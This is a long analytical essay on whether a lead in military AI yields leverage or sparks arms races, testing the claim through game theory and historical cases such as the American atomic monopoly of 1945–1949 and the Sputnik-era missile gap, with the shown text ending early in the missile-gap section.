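# Does a lead in military AI give a state leverage, and does it start an arms race?

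## What the claim says and how to test it

Military information capability is the ability to gather, process, protect or corrupt information in a conflict, and to make decisions with it. It covers sensing, intelligence analysis, navigation, command, targeting and cyber operations. Many governments and AI companies believe that the state with the best artificial intelligence will do all of these better than its rivals and so gain power over other states. Many also expect the rivals to see the danger and race to catch up.

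Officials have put the view in strong terms. Russian president Vladimir Putin has said that whichever country leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) cites this remark alongside China's commitment to become the dominant AI power by 2030. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, Pete Hegseth called the coming change in warfare "a race" and told the armed forces to build on their lead. CIA director John Ratcliffe has likened AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). On the Chinese side, Victor Gao, a think-tank vice-president who does not speak for the government, told a conference in Malaysia that China would never allow any country "to achieve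 AI dominance" (ChinaTechNews, *AI becomes the new arms race*, 2026).

Such statements show that influential people believe the claim, but they are poor evidence that it is true, since most of the speakers have budgets or positions to defend. Past competitions are a better test. Five predate the present AI boom: the American atomic monopoly after 1945, Sputnik and the "missile gap", Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, the precision weapons of the 1991 Gulf War, and satellite navigation. Three involve AI itself: its use in American targeting and command, the US export controls on AI chips, and the control of access to Claude Mythos, a model from the company Anthropic that can find and exploit software flaws. The list includes the atomic bomb, although it was not an information capability, because it is the lead people most often compare with AI.

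### What AI adds to military information

Sensing means detecting and tracking things. In the 1960s the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and the Soviet navy did not know this for years. AI helps by identifying missiles or troops in more satellite and drone images than human analysts could review.

Analysis turns sensor data into a judgement. Davis works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and described a project there that uses neural networks to search text, images and video together for signs that a state is working on nuclear weapons. Adding trade and financial records can expose the smuggling networks that supply the parts.

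Command means deciding what each unit does and telling it in time. If an enemy has mobile missile batteries, somebody has to match each battery with an aircraft or missile within range before the battery drives off. Software that tracks the batteries and proposes the matches speeds this up, and could coordinate simultaneous strikes by ships, aircraft and ground launchers.

Navigation, which means working out where a ship, missile or soldier is, now relies mostly on satellites. AI can guide an unmanned vehicle through hostile terrain using the vehicle's own sensors, and it may let formations of drones adjust to an enemy's moves as they fly.

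Cyber operations break into, disrupt or defend computer networks. An example is the alleged American effort to make North Korean missiles fail before launch by cyber and electronic means. AI can probe and map a network, which speeds up the search for weak points that an attacker could exploit or a defender could fix.

Davis wrote when military AI mostly meant pattern recognition, which could find things in large amounts of data if one knew what to look for. The technology has since become more broadly useful. ChinaTechNews reported that by the summer of 2026, National Security Agency officials were arguing that they needed Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems. Mythos is a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and was not built specifically for the military. Such a model can serve analysis, command and cyber operations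 together, which is one reason people now speak of a lead in AI as a single thing.

### A chain of four links

The claim is easier to test in pieces. It has four links:

1. **Lead.** A state gains a lead, which is best measured in time: how long a rival would need to reach the capability that the leader has now.
2. **Advantage.** The lead becomes a military advantage that the state's forces can use.
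3. **Leverage.** The advantage becomes an ability to get other states to do things or give things up.
4. **Reply.** Rivals respond by arming, and the leader responds in turn.

Any link can fail while the ones before it hold. Even the size of a lead depends on what one measures. ChinaTechNews cited American experts who put China perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, but probably years behind in making advanced chips. A country can also have the best models while its armed forces are unsure whether they may use them. In mid-July 2026, amid a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use, the US Air Force ordered contractors to remove the company's products from all their weapons software by September 1. Within a month, the contractors were told they could disregard the order for now.

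The third and fourth links are also in tension. A quick and effective reply erases the lead, so the more firmly one believes the fourth link, the shorter the period in which one should expect the third to bring any benefit.

Nye and Owens (1996) made this argument three decades ago in *America's Information Edge*. They claimed that the country best able to lead the information revolution would be more powerful than any other, and that for the foreseeable future this was the United States. Joseph Nye was a political scientist and dean at Harvard, and William Owens had been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American military. Their essay contains all four links. On the American lead, they noted that the United States spent more on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance than all other nations combined. They expected the advantage to come from tying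 sensors, command networks and precision weapons into one "system of systems" that could halt and reverse an attack at low risk to American troops.

Nye and Owens called this leverage the "information umbrella". During the Cold War, the United States had promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons, and this nuclear umbrella gave the allies a reason to stay close. Nye and Owens reasoned that, with the Soviet Union gone, states no longer shared one obvious threat but lacked a clear view of murky situations. Washington could supply that view to whichever states it chose, and they would be more inclined to work with Washington. This was already beginning in the Balkans, where American systems provided most of the picture on which NATO and United Nations forces relied. Nye and Owens also credited the 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, partly to American information, because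 monitoring made the parties confident that cheating would be detected and detailed maps reduced misunderstandings. Dayton is weaker evidence than it looks, because NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb forces only weeks before the talks, and it is hard to say how much the maps contributed on their own.

They were more careful about how other nations would respond than many who now make the argument. They wrote that the underlying technologies were for sale around the world and that any nation with the money and the will could use them, but that other nations had no particular incentive to build a rival system "so long as they believe they are not threatened by it". Whether a race followed would depend on how the United States used its lead, and refusing to share would add to other nations' incentives to match it. They also denied that the information edge would let Washington act coercively, and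 predicted influence over friends instead. Those who make the claim today talk of dominance and promise much more.

### Three forms of leverage

A state has leverage when a capability it holds lets it get another state to do something or give something up. Leverage comes in three forms.

A state can threaten a rival to keep it from starting something (deterrence) or to make it change what it is already doing (compellence). Compellence is usually harder because the rival has to back down publicly, whereas a deterred state can claim it never meant to act. Compellence is also easier to study because the rival's change in behavior is visible, while historians can disagree for decades about whether anyone planned an attack that never came.

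A state can also make promises, as under the information umbrella, where it offers to share what it sees with states that work with it. Or it can practise access control, which means deciding which states may buy or use a technology, and on what terms. Access control works on states that depend on the technology and cannot get it elsewhere, but each use of access control gives those states a reason to find another source.

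### Arms races, and why beliefs decide them

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up military capability unusually fast, each largely in response to the other. Two states that arm quickly for their own reasons, such as to please an industry or to watch a third country, are not in a race. Whether the AI competition meets this definition is disputed. A rival can respond with a matching reply, which builds the same capability as the leader has, or an offsetting reply, which blunts the leader's capability by other and usually cheaper means. For example, a state that cannot afford spy satellites may learn to hide from them.

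Arms races can start even between states that only want safety. In what is called the security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, so both end up arming. For example, a state may want better sensors for early warning of an attack, but a rival whose nuclear deterrent consists of mobile missiles will notice that the same sensors could find those missiles and help destroy them all in one strike. Davis pointed out that the perception of such a capability could upset deterrence, even if the sensors worked less well than the rival feared.

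Simple game theory shows when such fears lead to a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that states should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The paper sets out how that view ranks the outcomes when two states can each race or hold back. On that view, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

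| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even a state that felt certain its rival would hold back would race to get 4 instead of 3.

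In another version of the game, mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because both sides save money, avoid accidents and get through crises more calmly. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B races, A should still race, since it gets 2 rather than 0. But if B holds back, A now does best to hold back too, since it gets 5 rather than 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag together but each is tempted to chase a hare instead. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race, because in either case neither state wants to change course alone.

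Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself. Restraint then brings A an average of 5*p*, and racing brings 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2, so restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival 60 percent likely to hold back will race, while one with the same aims that puts the chance at 70 percent will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint brings only 3*p* and racing still brings 2*p* + 2, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

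The two-thirds threshold applies only to this example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned against reading anything into their numbers beyond how they rank the outcomes. To get a stag hunt, they changed three payoffs, ending with 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a race by both and 0 for lone restraint. With those numbers, the threshold drops to one-third. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, though, every stag hunt has some threshold between zero and one.

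Much then depends on which table describes the world, and the argument here is less clear-cut. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered the value of a race by both states because haste makes catastrophes more likely. They lowered the value of racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. They raised the value of mutual restraint because cooperation and deterrence could limit the dangers. Someone who expects the winner to dominate will reject the lower value for racing alone, and probably the higher value for mutual restraint, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. The two governments may also see different tables, with the leading state seeing a prisoner's dilemma while its rival would gladly have settled for restraint.

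Their most useful point for judging actual competitions is that a state that races signals to its rival that restraint will go unrewarded. This lowers the rival's *p* and can bring about the race that the first state feared. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, with its order to speed up "Military AI Dominance", is the kind of signal they had in mind, although it concerns the armed forces' adoption of AI, not a race to AGI.

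### A secret cannot threaten, and a revealed secret can be lost

If so much depends on beliefs about the rival, it matters that information capabilities are hard to observe. Outsiders can count a state's warships, but they can't see how good its codebreaking service or hacking units are, and the state usually wants to keep that hidden.

Some military capabilities depend on a weakness that the adversary does not know it has. The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long call these capabilities clandestine. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a method of breaking into a missile's software may be worth nothing once the enemy has patched the software. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) describes the resulting dilemma. A state that reveals such a capability may lose it, while a state that hides it gets no political use from it, because nobody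 yields to a power they have never heard of. Boasting without proof does not solve the problem, since the adversary will probably not believe it (Green and Long, 2017, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*). Long described a further danger of secrecy in an interview with *International Security* (*Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, 2021). If both sides hide their strongest capabilities, both may be too optimistic about a war, and deterrence is then more likely to fail.

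They argue that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability should consider whether it has other ways of doing the same job and how easily the adversary could fix the weakness. It should hide a unique capability that the adversary could easily counter. Their example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. A state has more reason to reveal a capability that is one of several and hard to counter. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration made public its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio. It had other sources, and the Soviet Union would have had to spend a lot of money and overcome resistance from its own air defence bureaucracy to introduce new procedures and codes.

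The hunt for Soviet missile submarines shows how the choice can change over time. In the 1960s the Americans kept their tracking ability secret because it gave them unique warning of a major war, and the Soviets could have ended it by building quieter submarines. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviet navy then built missiles of much longer range and kept its submarines near home, where it could protect them. This was an offsetting reply, and the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. In *Article Review 145*, James Holmes of the US Naval War College (2020) agreed that Western tracking pushed the submarines back, but added that longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy act on a preference for defence that it had always had. Even a clear case of offsetting may therefore have causes besides the rival's lead.

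By the 1980s American admirals were describing their regained ability in open testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union could not easily build quiet submarines, and they wanted Soviet leaders to conclude that competing was too expensive. Long judged this "fairly effective", based in part on an interview with a former American policymaker, who is a good source on American intentions but less so on how Soviet leaders felt.

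There are ways around the dilemma, though all have drawbacks. A state can show what it can do and hide how. Holmes thought this was the normal case, and Green and Long gave the example of stealth aircraft. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft existed but fed it false technical details. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Timing also matters. In the same interview, Long doubted that revealing a secret in a crisis achieves much, because the rival can retreat, repair its weaknesses and resume the dispute two years later. The gain lasts only if the leading state can consolidate it, which is more likely in a long peacetime competition.

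A threat to exploit a hidden flaw in a rival's networks is hard to make, because revealing the flaw lets the rival fix it. A promise to help an ally is a much safer form of leverage, because an ally who receives a picture of enemy positions learns that the capability exists but not how to defeat it. AI adds a problem that submarine hunters did not face, because the models the Pentagon relies on are closely related to products anyone can use. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) warned that adversaries can extract the logic of those public models without breaking into any military system. They can do this through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. A rival that can study a model may be able to copy it as well as counter it, and copying makes the capability cheap to match.

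### Four questions for every case

Four questions carry the claim from theory to the record.

**How large was the lead, and what did the rival believe about it?** The size of the lead should be given in months or years where the record allows. The rival's beliefs should be assessed separately, because a rival can only be frightened by a lead it believes in, whether or not the lead is real.

**What did the leader seek, and what did it get?** A reader who doesn't know what the leader sought could mistake any welcome event during the lead for a result of it. A concession supports the claim only if the rival probably would not have made it anyway.

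**How did the rival reply, at what cost and how soon?** A leader has plenty of time to use its advantage if its rival takes twenty years to match it, but may have almost none if the rival finds a cheap way to offset it within two years, even if the leader's technology remains the best in the world.

**What slowed or ended the competition?** It may have been a treaty, or a rival may have run out of money, lost interest, or found that the technology was not worth pursuing.

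## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and every government knew it. Few technological leads have been so clear. Writers on AI strategy still invoke this one, for instance when they call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the wartime programme that built the first bombs. If a technological lead gives a state leverage over its rivals, the effect should be visible in these years.

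### Four years, and not many bombs

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, so the lead lasted a little over four years. Most American officials expected it to last longer. In 1945 many soldiers and politicians in the West considered the Soviet Union backward and thought it would need many years to build a bomb, according to a New York Review of Books review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, a history of the Soviet project by David Holloway of Stanford University. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953, five years away, the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible. It repeated both dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

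They did have some good information. One American report with the same dates, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, noted that slow progress had alarmed the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947. The project was indeed late, and the test came twenty months after the target the Soviet government had set in 1946, as Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. But the delay did not mean that a Soviet bomb was still far off. Washington at least learned of the test quickly. Officials such as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, who feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor", had pressed for a way to detect foreign tests, and an interim monitoring network was running by the spring of 1949, as Burr describes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. President Truman announced the Soviet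 explosion on September 23.

The size of the American arsenal was secret. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs" (Federation of American Scientists, 2010, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*). The Department of Energy (1993) eventually published official totals, which are lower than another series still in circulation, given in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

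| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

By either count, the United States had very few bombs while the victors were arguing over the shape of post-war Europe, and it had many only when its monopoly was about to end. Secrecy usually protects a strength that an enemy could counter, but here it also hid how small the early stockpile was.

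American planners did not think the bomb would win a war by itself either. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, concluded that atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that the chiefs approved that December assumed that Soviet armies would advance across Western Europe despite the bombing. The Western allies would hold Britain and North Africa, then have to fight their way back as they had in 1944. Holloway concludes from fragmentary evidence that Soviet planners pictured the next war in much the same way. Although the United States was the only country with the bomb, this gave it a much smaller military advantage than one might expect from a monopoly.

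### London, the Baruch Plan and Berlin

Truman bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki mainly to force Japan's surrender, but he also expected the new weapon to strengthen his position with Stalin. In September 1945, the foreign ministers of the victorious powers met in London to discuss the peace treaties. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, wanted changes in the governments of Romania and Bulgaria, which Soviet forces occupied. The Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more willing to compromise, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, refused to give way, and the meeting ended without agreement.

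Stalin had chosen this stance deliberately. Holloway argues that Stalin expected the United States to use the bomb to pressure him, and thought that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Stalin called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko also found in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that Hiroshima hardened Stalin's policy in the short term, according to a review in Times Higher Education. When the ministers met again in Moscow that December, Byrnes gave more ground than the Soviets did, settling for token additions to the Romanian and Bulgarian governments.

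Some evidence from the weeks before London points the other way. Gar Alperovitz, who argued in the 1960s that Truman used the bomb largely to impress Moscow, saw a firmer American line in the summer of 1945 and a new Soviet willingness to yield. In August, for example, the Bulgarian authorities postponed an election after Western protests. But even in his account, as Gill summarised it in *Cold War Origins*, the concessions stopped by September. Moscow also gave up little, since postponing an election left Soviet troops where they were.

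With the Baruch Plan, the United States tried to trade its monopoly for international control of atomic work. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the uranium mine onward, and would inspect all countries. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls.

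Each side had an understandable objection to the other's plan. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm in return for a promise that nobody could check. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. Offering to give up its monopoly gained the United States nothing, because the Soviet Union was unwilling to freeze a position in which it was behind.

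The United States came closest to making a nuclear threat during the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 Stalin cut the land and water routes to the city's western sectors, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Europe. The move signalled that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. Holloway calls it the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in these years, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons.

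Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months. He lifted it in May 1949, after Western aircraft had supplied the city through the winter and a Western embargo had hurt the economy of eastern Germany. The bombers therefore probably did not make him back down, but they may have helped deter him from escalating. Soviet pilots harassed the transport aircraft but did not try to shoot them down, although doing so would have broken the airlift.

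### Did the bomb hold Stalin back?

The best evidence that the monopoly worked is that the Soviet Union, which had the largest army in Europe, did not use it against the West between 1945 and 1949, even during the crisis over Berlin, which Soviet troops surrounded. Holloway accepts part of this. He thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise in negotiations. These effects are compatible, because a leader who wants to avoid a fight but fears looking weak will avoid war and still refuse to make concessions.

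It is harder to say how much of the caution came from the bomb. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and left the European part of the country in ruins, which was reason enough to avoid another one. Events in Korea also suggest that Stalin did not base such decisions on the nuclear balance. On September 24, 1949, almost four weeks after the first Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, not to attack the South. Four months later Stalin changed his mind. By then the Soviet Union had only enough plutonium for three bombs, and Holloway thinks that the communist victory in China mattered more to the decision than the Soviet bomb.

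The monopoly failed to change Stalin's position on Romania, but it had a clearer effect on America's friends. Having the bomb made American leaders more confident about promising to defend other countries, above all in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which founded NATO with a dozen members. That promise mattered a great deal to Western European governments, which faced a much larger Soviet army.

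### Problem Number One

The Soviet Union had known about the bomb for years before Hiroshima. In October 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, passed on a secret British study that concluded a bomb was feasible. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin authorised a small project in September 1942. In early 1945 it employed perhaps a thousand people, David Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). In May its leaders asked for only about 400 more at the main laboratory. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project but felt no need to hurry, even as the Americans prepared their first test.

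Four years of secret reports had led only to a Soviet laboratory project. The bombing of Hiroshima prompted Stalin to turn it into a national crash programme, under a decree he signed two weeks later, on August 20, 1945. Although the Soviet Union and the United States were still formally allies, Stalin saw the bombing as a move against his country, meant to deny it gains in East Asia and to give Washington an advantage in the peace settlement.

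In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the bomb project, to work "on a Russian scale" and to spare no expense. Officials called the bomb "Problem Number One". By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 worked in construction and about 100,000 in laboratories and production plants. The project used this labour while much of the country still had to be rebuilt.

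Espionage sped up the Soviet bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, supplied details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and left the physicists to investigate them independently. Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union had built a strong community of physicists in the 1920s and 1930s, who could check and use what the spies sent. He thinks these physicists would have succeeded without espionage, only more slowly.

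The United States also tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands, an early case of access control. American troops removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to come under Soviet occupation. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had already arranged for the bombing of a German uranium plant. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled some 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. The lack of material hurt the Soviet program, whose officials did not know in August 1945 where they would get enough uranium. A search party found a hidden store of a hundred tons in Germany, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Then in 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Groves had assumed that the deposits known in 1945 were most of what existed, but few governments had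 yet had any reason to look for uranium.

Alongside this matching reply, the Soviet Union strengthened its air defences against American bombers and reorganised its ground and air forces for large offensives. This was an offsetting reply, in which the Soviet army would take Western Europe if the United States bombed Soviet cities.

In January 1950 Truman responded to the Soviet test by announcing that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to ignite a far larger one. The United States tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a full one in November 1955, so this second American lead lasted about three years. By then each side was building in response to the other, which makes this an arms race in the strict sense. The Soviet bomb project dated from 1942, so the American monopoly did not create Soviet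 interest in the bomb, but it did set the project's pace.

### Why nobody struck first

A state that expects to lose a monopoly can try to stop its rival by force before that happens, and some Americans wanted to do so. Groves argued in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The most prominent public talk of preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later a newspaper quoted General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, as saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, the air force suspended Anderson, and Truman told the public that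 preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

Many Americans had sincere moral objections to a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, but there were military objections too. NSC 68, the strategy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950 in response to the Soviet test, rejected such an attack as repugnant to many Americans. It also judged that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The United States had thirteen atomic bombs in 1947, when the Soviet Union was years from building one, and by the time the American arsenal had grown to hundreds, the Soviet Union had a few bombs of its own.

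The faulty estimates probably mattered as well, because officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had no reason to make a terrible decision in 1948. A state that overestimates its lead is likely to let its period of greatest advantage pass, which may have been fortunate in this case.

### Do nuclear threats succeed more often?

One country's experience over four years may not be typical, so political scientists have studied larger sets of cases. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are of little use for compellence, but Matthew Kroenig thinks the side with more of them tends to win crises.

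*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) studied 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up, and threatened force if it refused. Some threats came from several states at once, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

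Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in ten cases, or 20 percent of the time, while challengers without nuclear weapons succeeded 32 percent of the time. When only the challenger had the bomb, the rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent for all other pairs. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes and other factors, the estimated chance of success was 29 percent for a nuclear challenger and 41 percent for a non-nuclear one, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that the bomb does not help threats succeed, but not that it makes them fail.

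They explain the result by the nature of the weapon. A nuclear bomb cannot seize a province or free a hostage. Using one would do the state enormous political damage, and a state that is trying to coerce another seldom has its own survival at stake, so the target doubts that it would carry out the threat. Because the argument rests on how destructive nuclear weapons are, it applies less to a capability that a state can use often and with little political damage, such as breaking into a rival's networks.

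Some of the failures on their list are poor tests. Six are South African threats against neighbours in the 1980s, when South Africa kept its bombs secret, and five are threats by Israel, which has never acknowledged having any. A target that is unsure whether a weapon exists has less reason to yield to it. But leaving out those eleven would raise the success rate for nuclear states to 26 percent at most, still below the rate for states without the bomb.

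*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) starts from the idea of brinkmanship, in which each side in a crisis raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. A state with the larger arsenal would suffer somewhat less in such a war, so it can accept a greater risk and should win more often. Kroenig divided 20 crises from a widely used database into 52 observations of one state facing another, and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to achieve its goals.

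The two sides criticized each other's data in an exchange on the political science blog *Duck of Minerva*. Kroenig (2013) called the findings from the threat data "bizarre" because hardly anything predicted success except a show of force during the crisis, and some of the models implied that weaker states coerce better than strong ones. He took this as a sign that the coding was biased. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that weak states often have good reasons to resist, such as their reputation or politics at home, and that Kroenig's own results also showed no effect of conventional strength.

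Sechser and Fuhrmann had more specific objections to Kroenig's 52 observations. He counted each confrontation twice, so the Cuban missile crisis appeared once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat. He also compared arsenals pair by pair and ignored alliances. The Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin crisis of 1961 although the United States had far more nuclear weapons, which ought to count against his theory. But the Soviet Union had more than Britain or France, so splitting the crisis into pairs produced four observations in which the side with more weapons won. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappeared.

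The databases also record different things. Kroenig's includes crises in which nobody made a demand. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union protested. Kroenig counts this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither had threatened the other. A state can also win a crisis by fighting, or because its opponent did not care much, so a win does not necessarily show that a threat worked. The United States and its allies won the Gulf War in 1991, but their threat had failed, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait until they attacked. As *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out, studies have found no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one depending on choices about what to count.

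Sechser and Fuhrmann are more convincing on these points, and other work has further weakened Kroenig's result. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev re-examined his data in *Survivability not Superiority* and found that a state's ability to protect its weapons from a first strike mattered more than having a larger number of them. They also warned that the sample was too small for strong conclusions.

Success rates also have a weakness, because a strong state may ask for more. In a hypothetical example from a contributor to *Duck of Minerva*, strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and each succeeds half the time. Their success rates are identical, but the strong states get 45 percent on average and the weak ones get 15. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states picked harder fights, and found that only 51 percent of their demands concerned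 territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other states. This suggests that nuclear states did not pick harder issues, but it doesn't show how much they demanded on each one.

Neither collection has much evidence on 1945 to 1949. Kroenig's covers only crises between nuclear-armed states, and before August 1949 only the United States had the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats includes no American threat before 1964, since Truman preferred hints to ultimatums. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that when states see a confrontation coming, those likely to give way stay out of it. The states that remain are evenly matched, so the size of their arsenals no longer predicts who will win. A large nuclear advantage should help only when the threat takes the target by surprise. By that reasoning, the United States would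 have had its best chance of using the bomb to influence Stalin in the first weeks after Hiroshima, before he had settled on a policy. Those are the only weeks for which there is any evidence of Soviet concessions.

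## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. They called this supposed lead the missile gap. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, but in these years it never had more of them in service than the United States did. The belief in a gap still led the United States to build up its arms.

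### A rocket that could reach America

The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test on August 26, 1957. On October 4 it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the world's first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, call the launch a psychological shock to the American public. The Soviets launched a second, much heavier satellite a month later.

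The rocket worried American officials more than the satellite did. Analysts calculated the power of its engines from the weight of the satellites. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) estimated that a two-stage rocket able to lift the second satellite could probably carry a 2,000-pound warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles, far enough to reach the United States from deep inside Soviet territory. It also noted that launching a satellite does not prove that a missile would be accurate, because a satellite can still circle the earth after a guidance error too large for a missile meant to land within five nautical miles of its target.

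The rocket was also an impractical weapon. Crews could not leave its very cold fuel in the missile for long, and it needed an enormous launch site. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile, but nobody in Washington knew this at the time.

The Soviet lead in testing was short. The United States launched its own satellite on January 31, 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, and flew an ICBM over its full range that November. It put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, and the Soviet Union followed in January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

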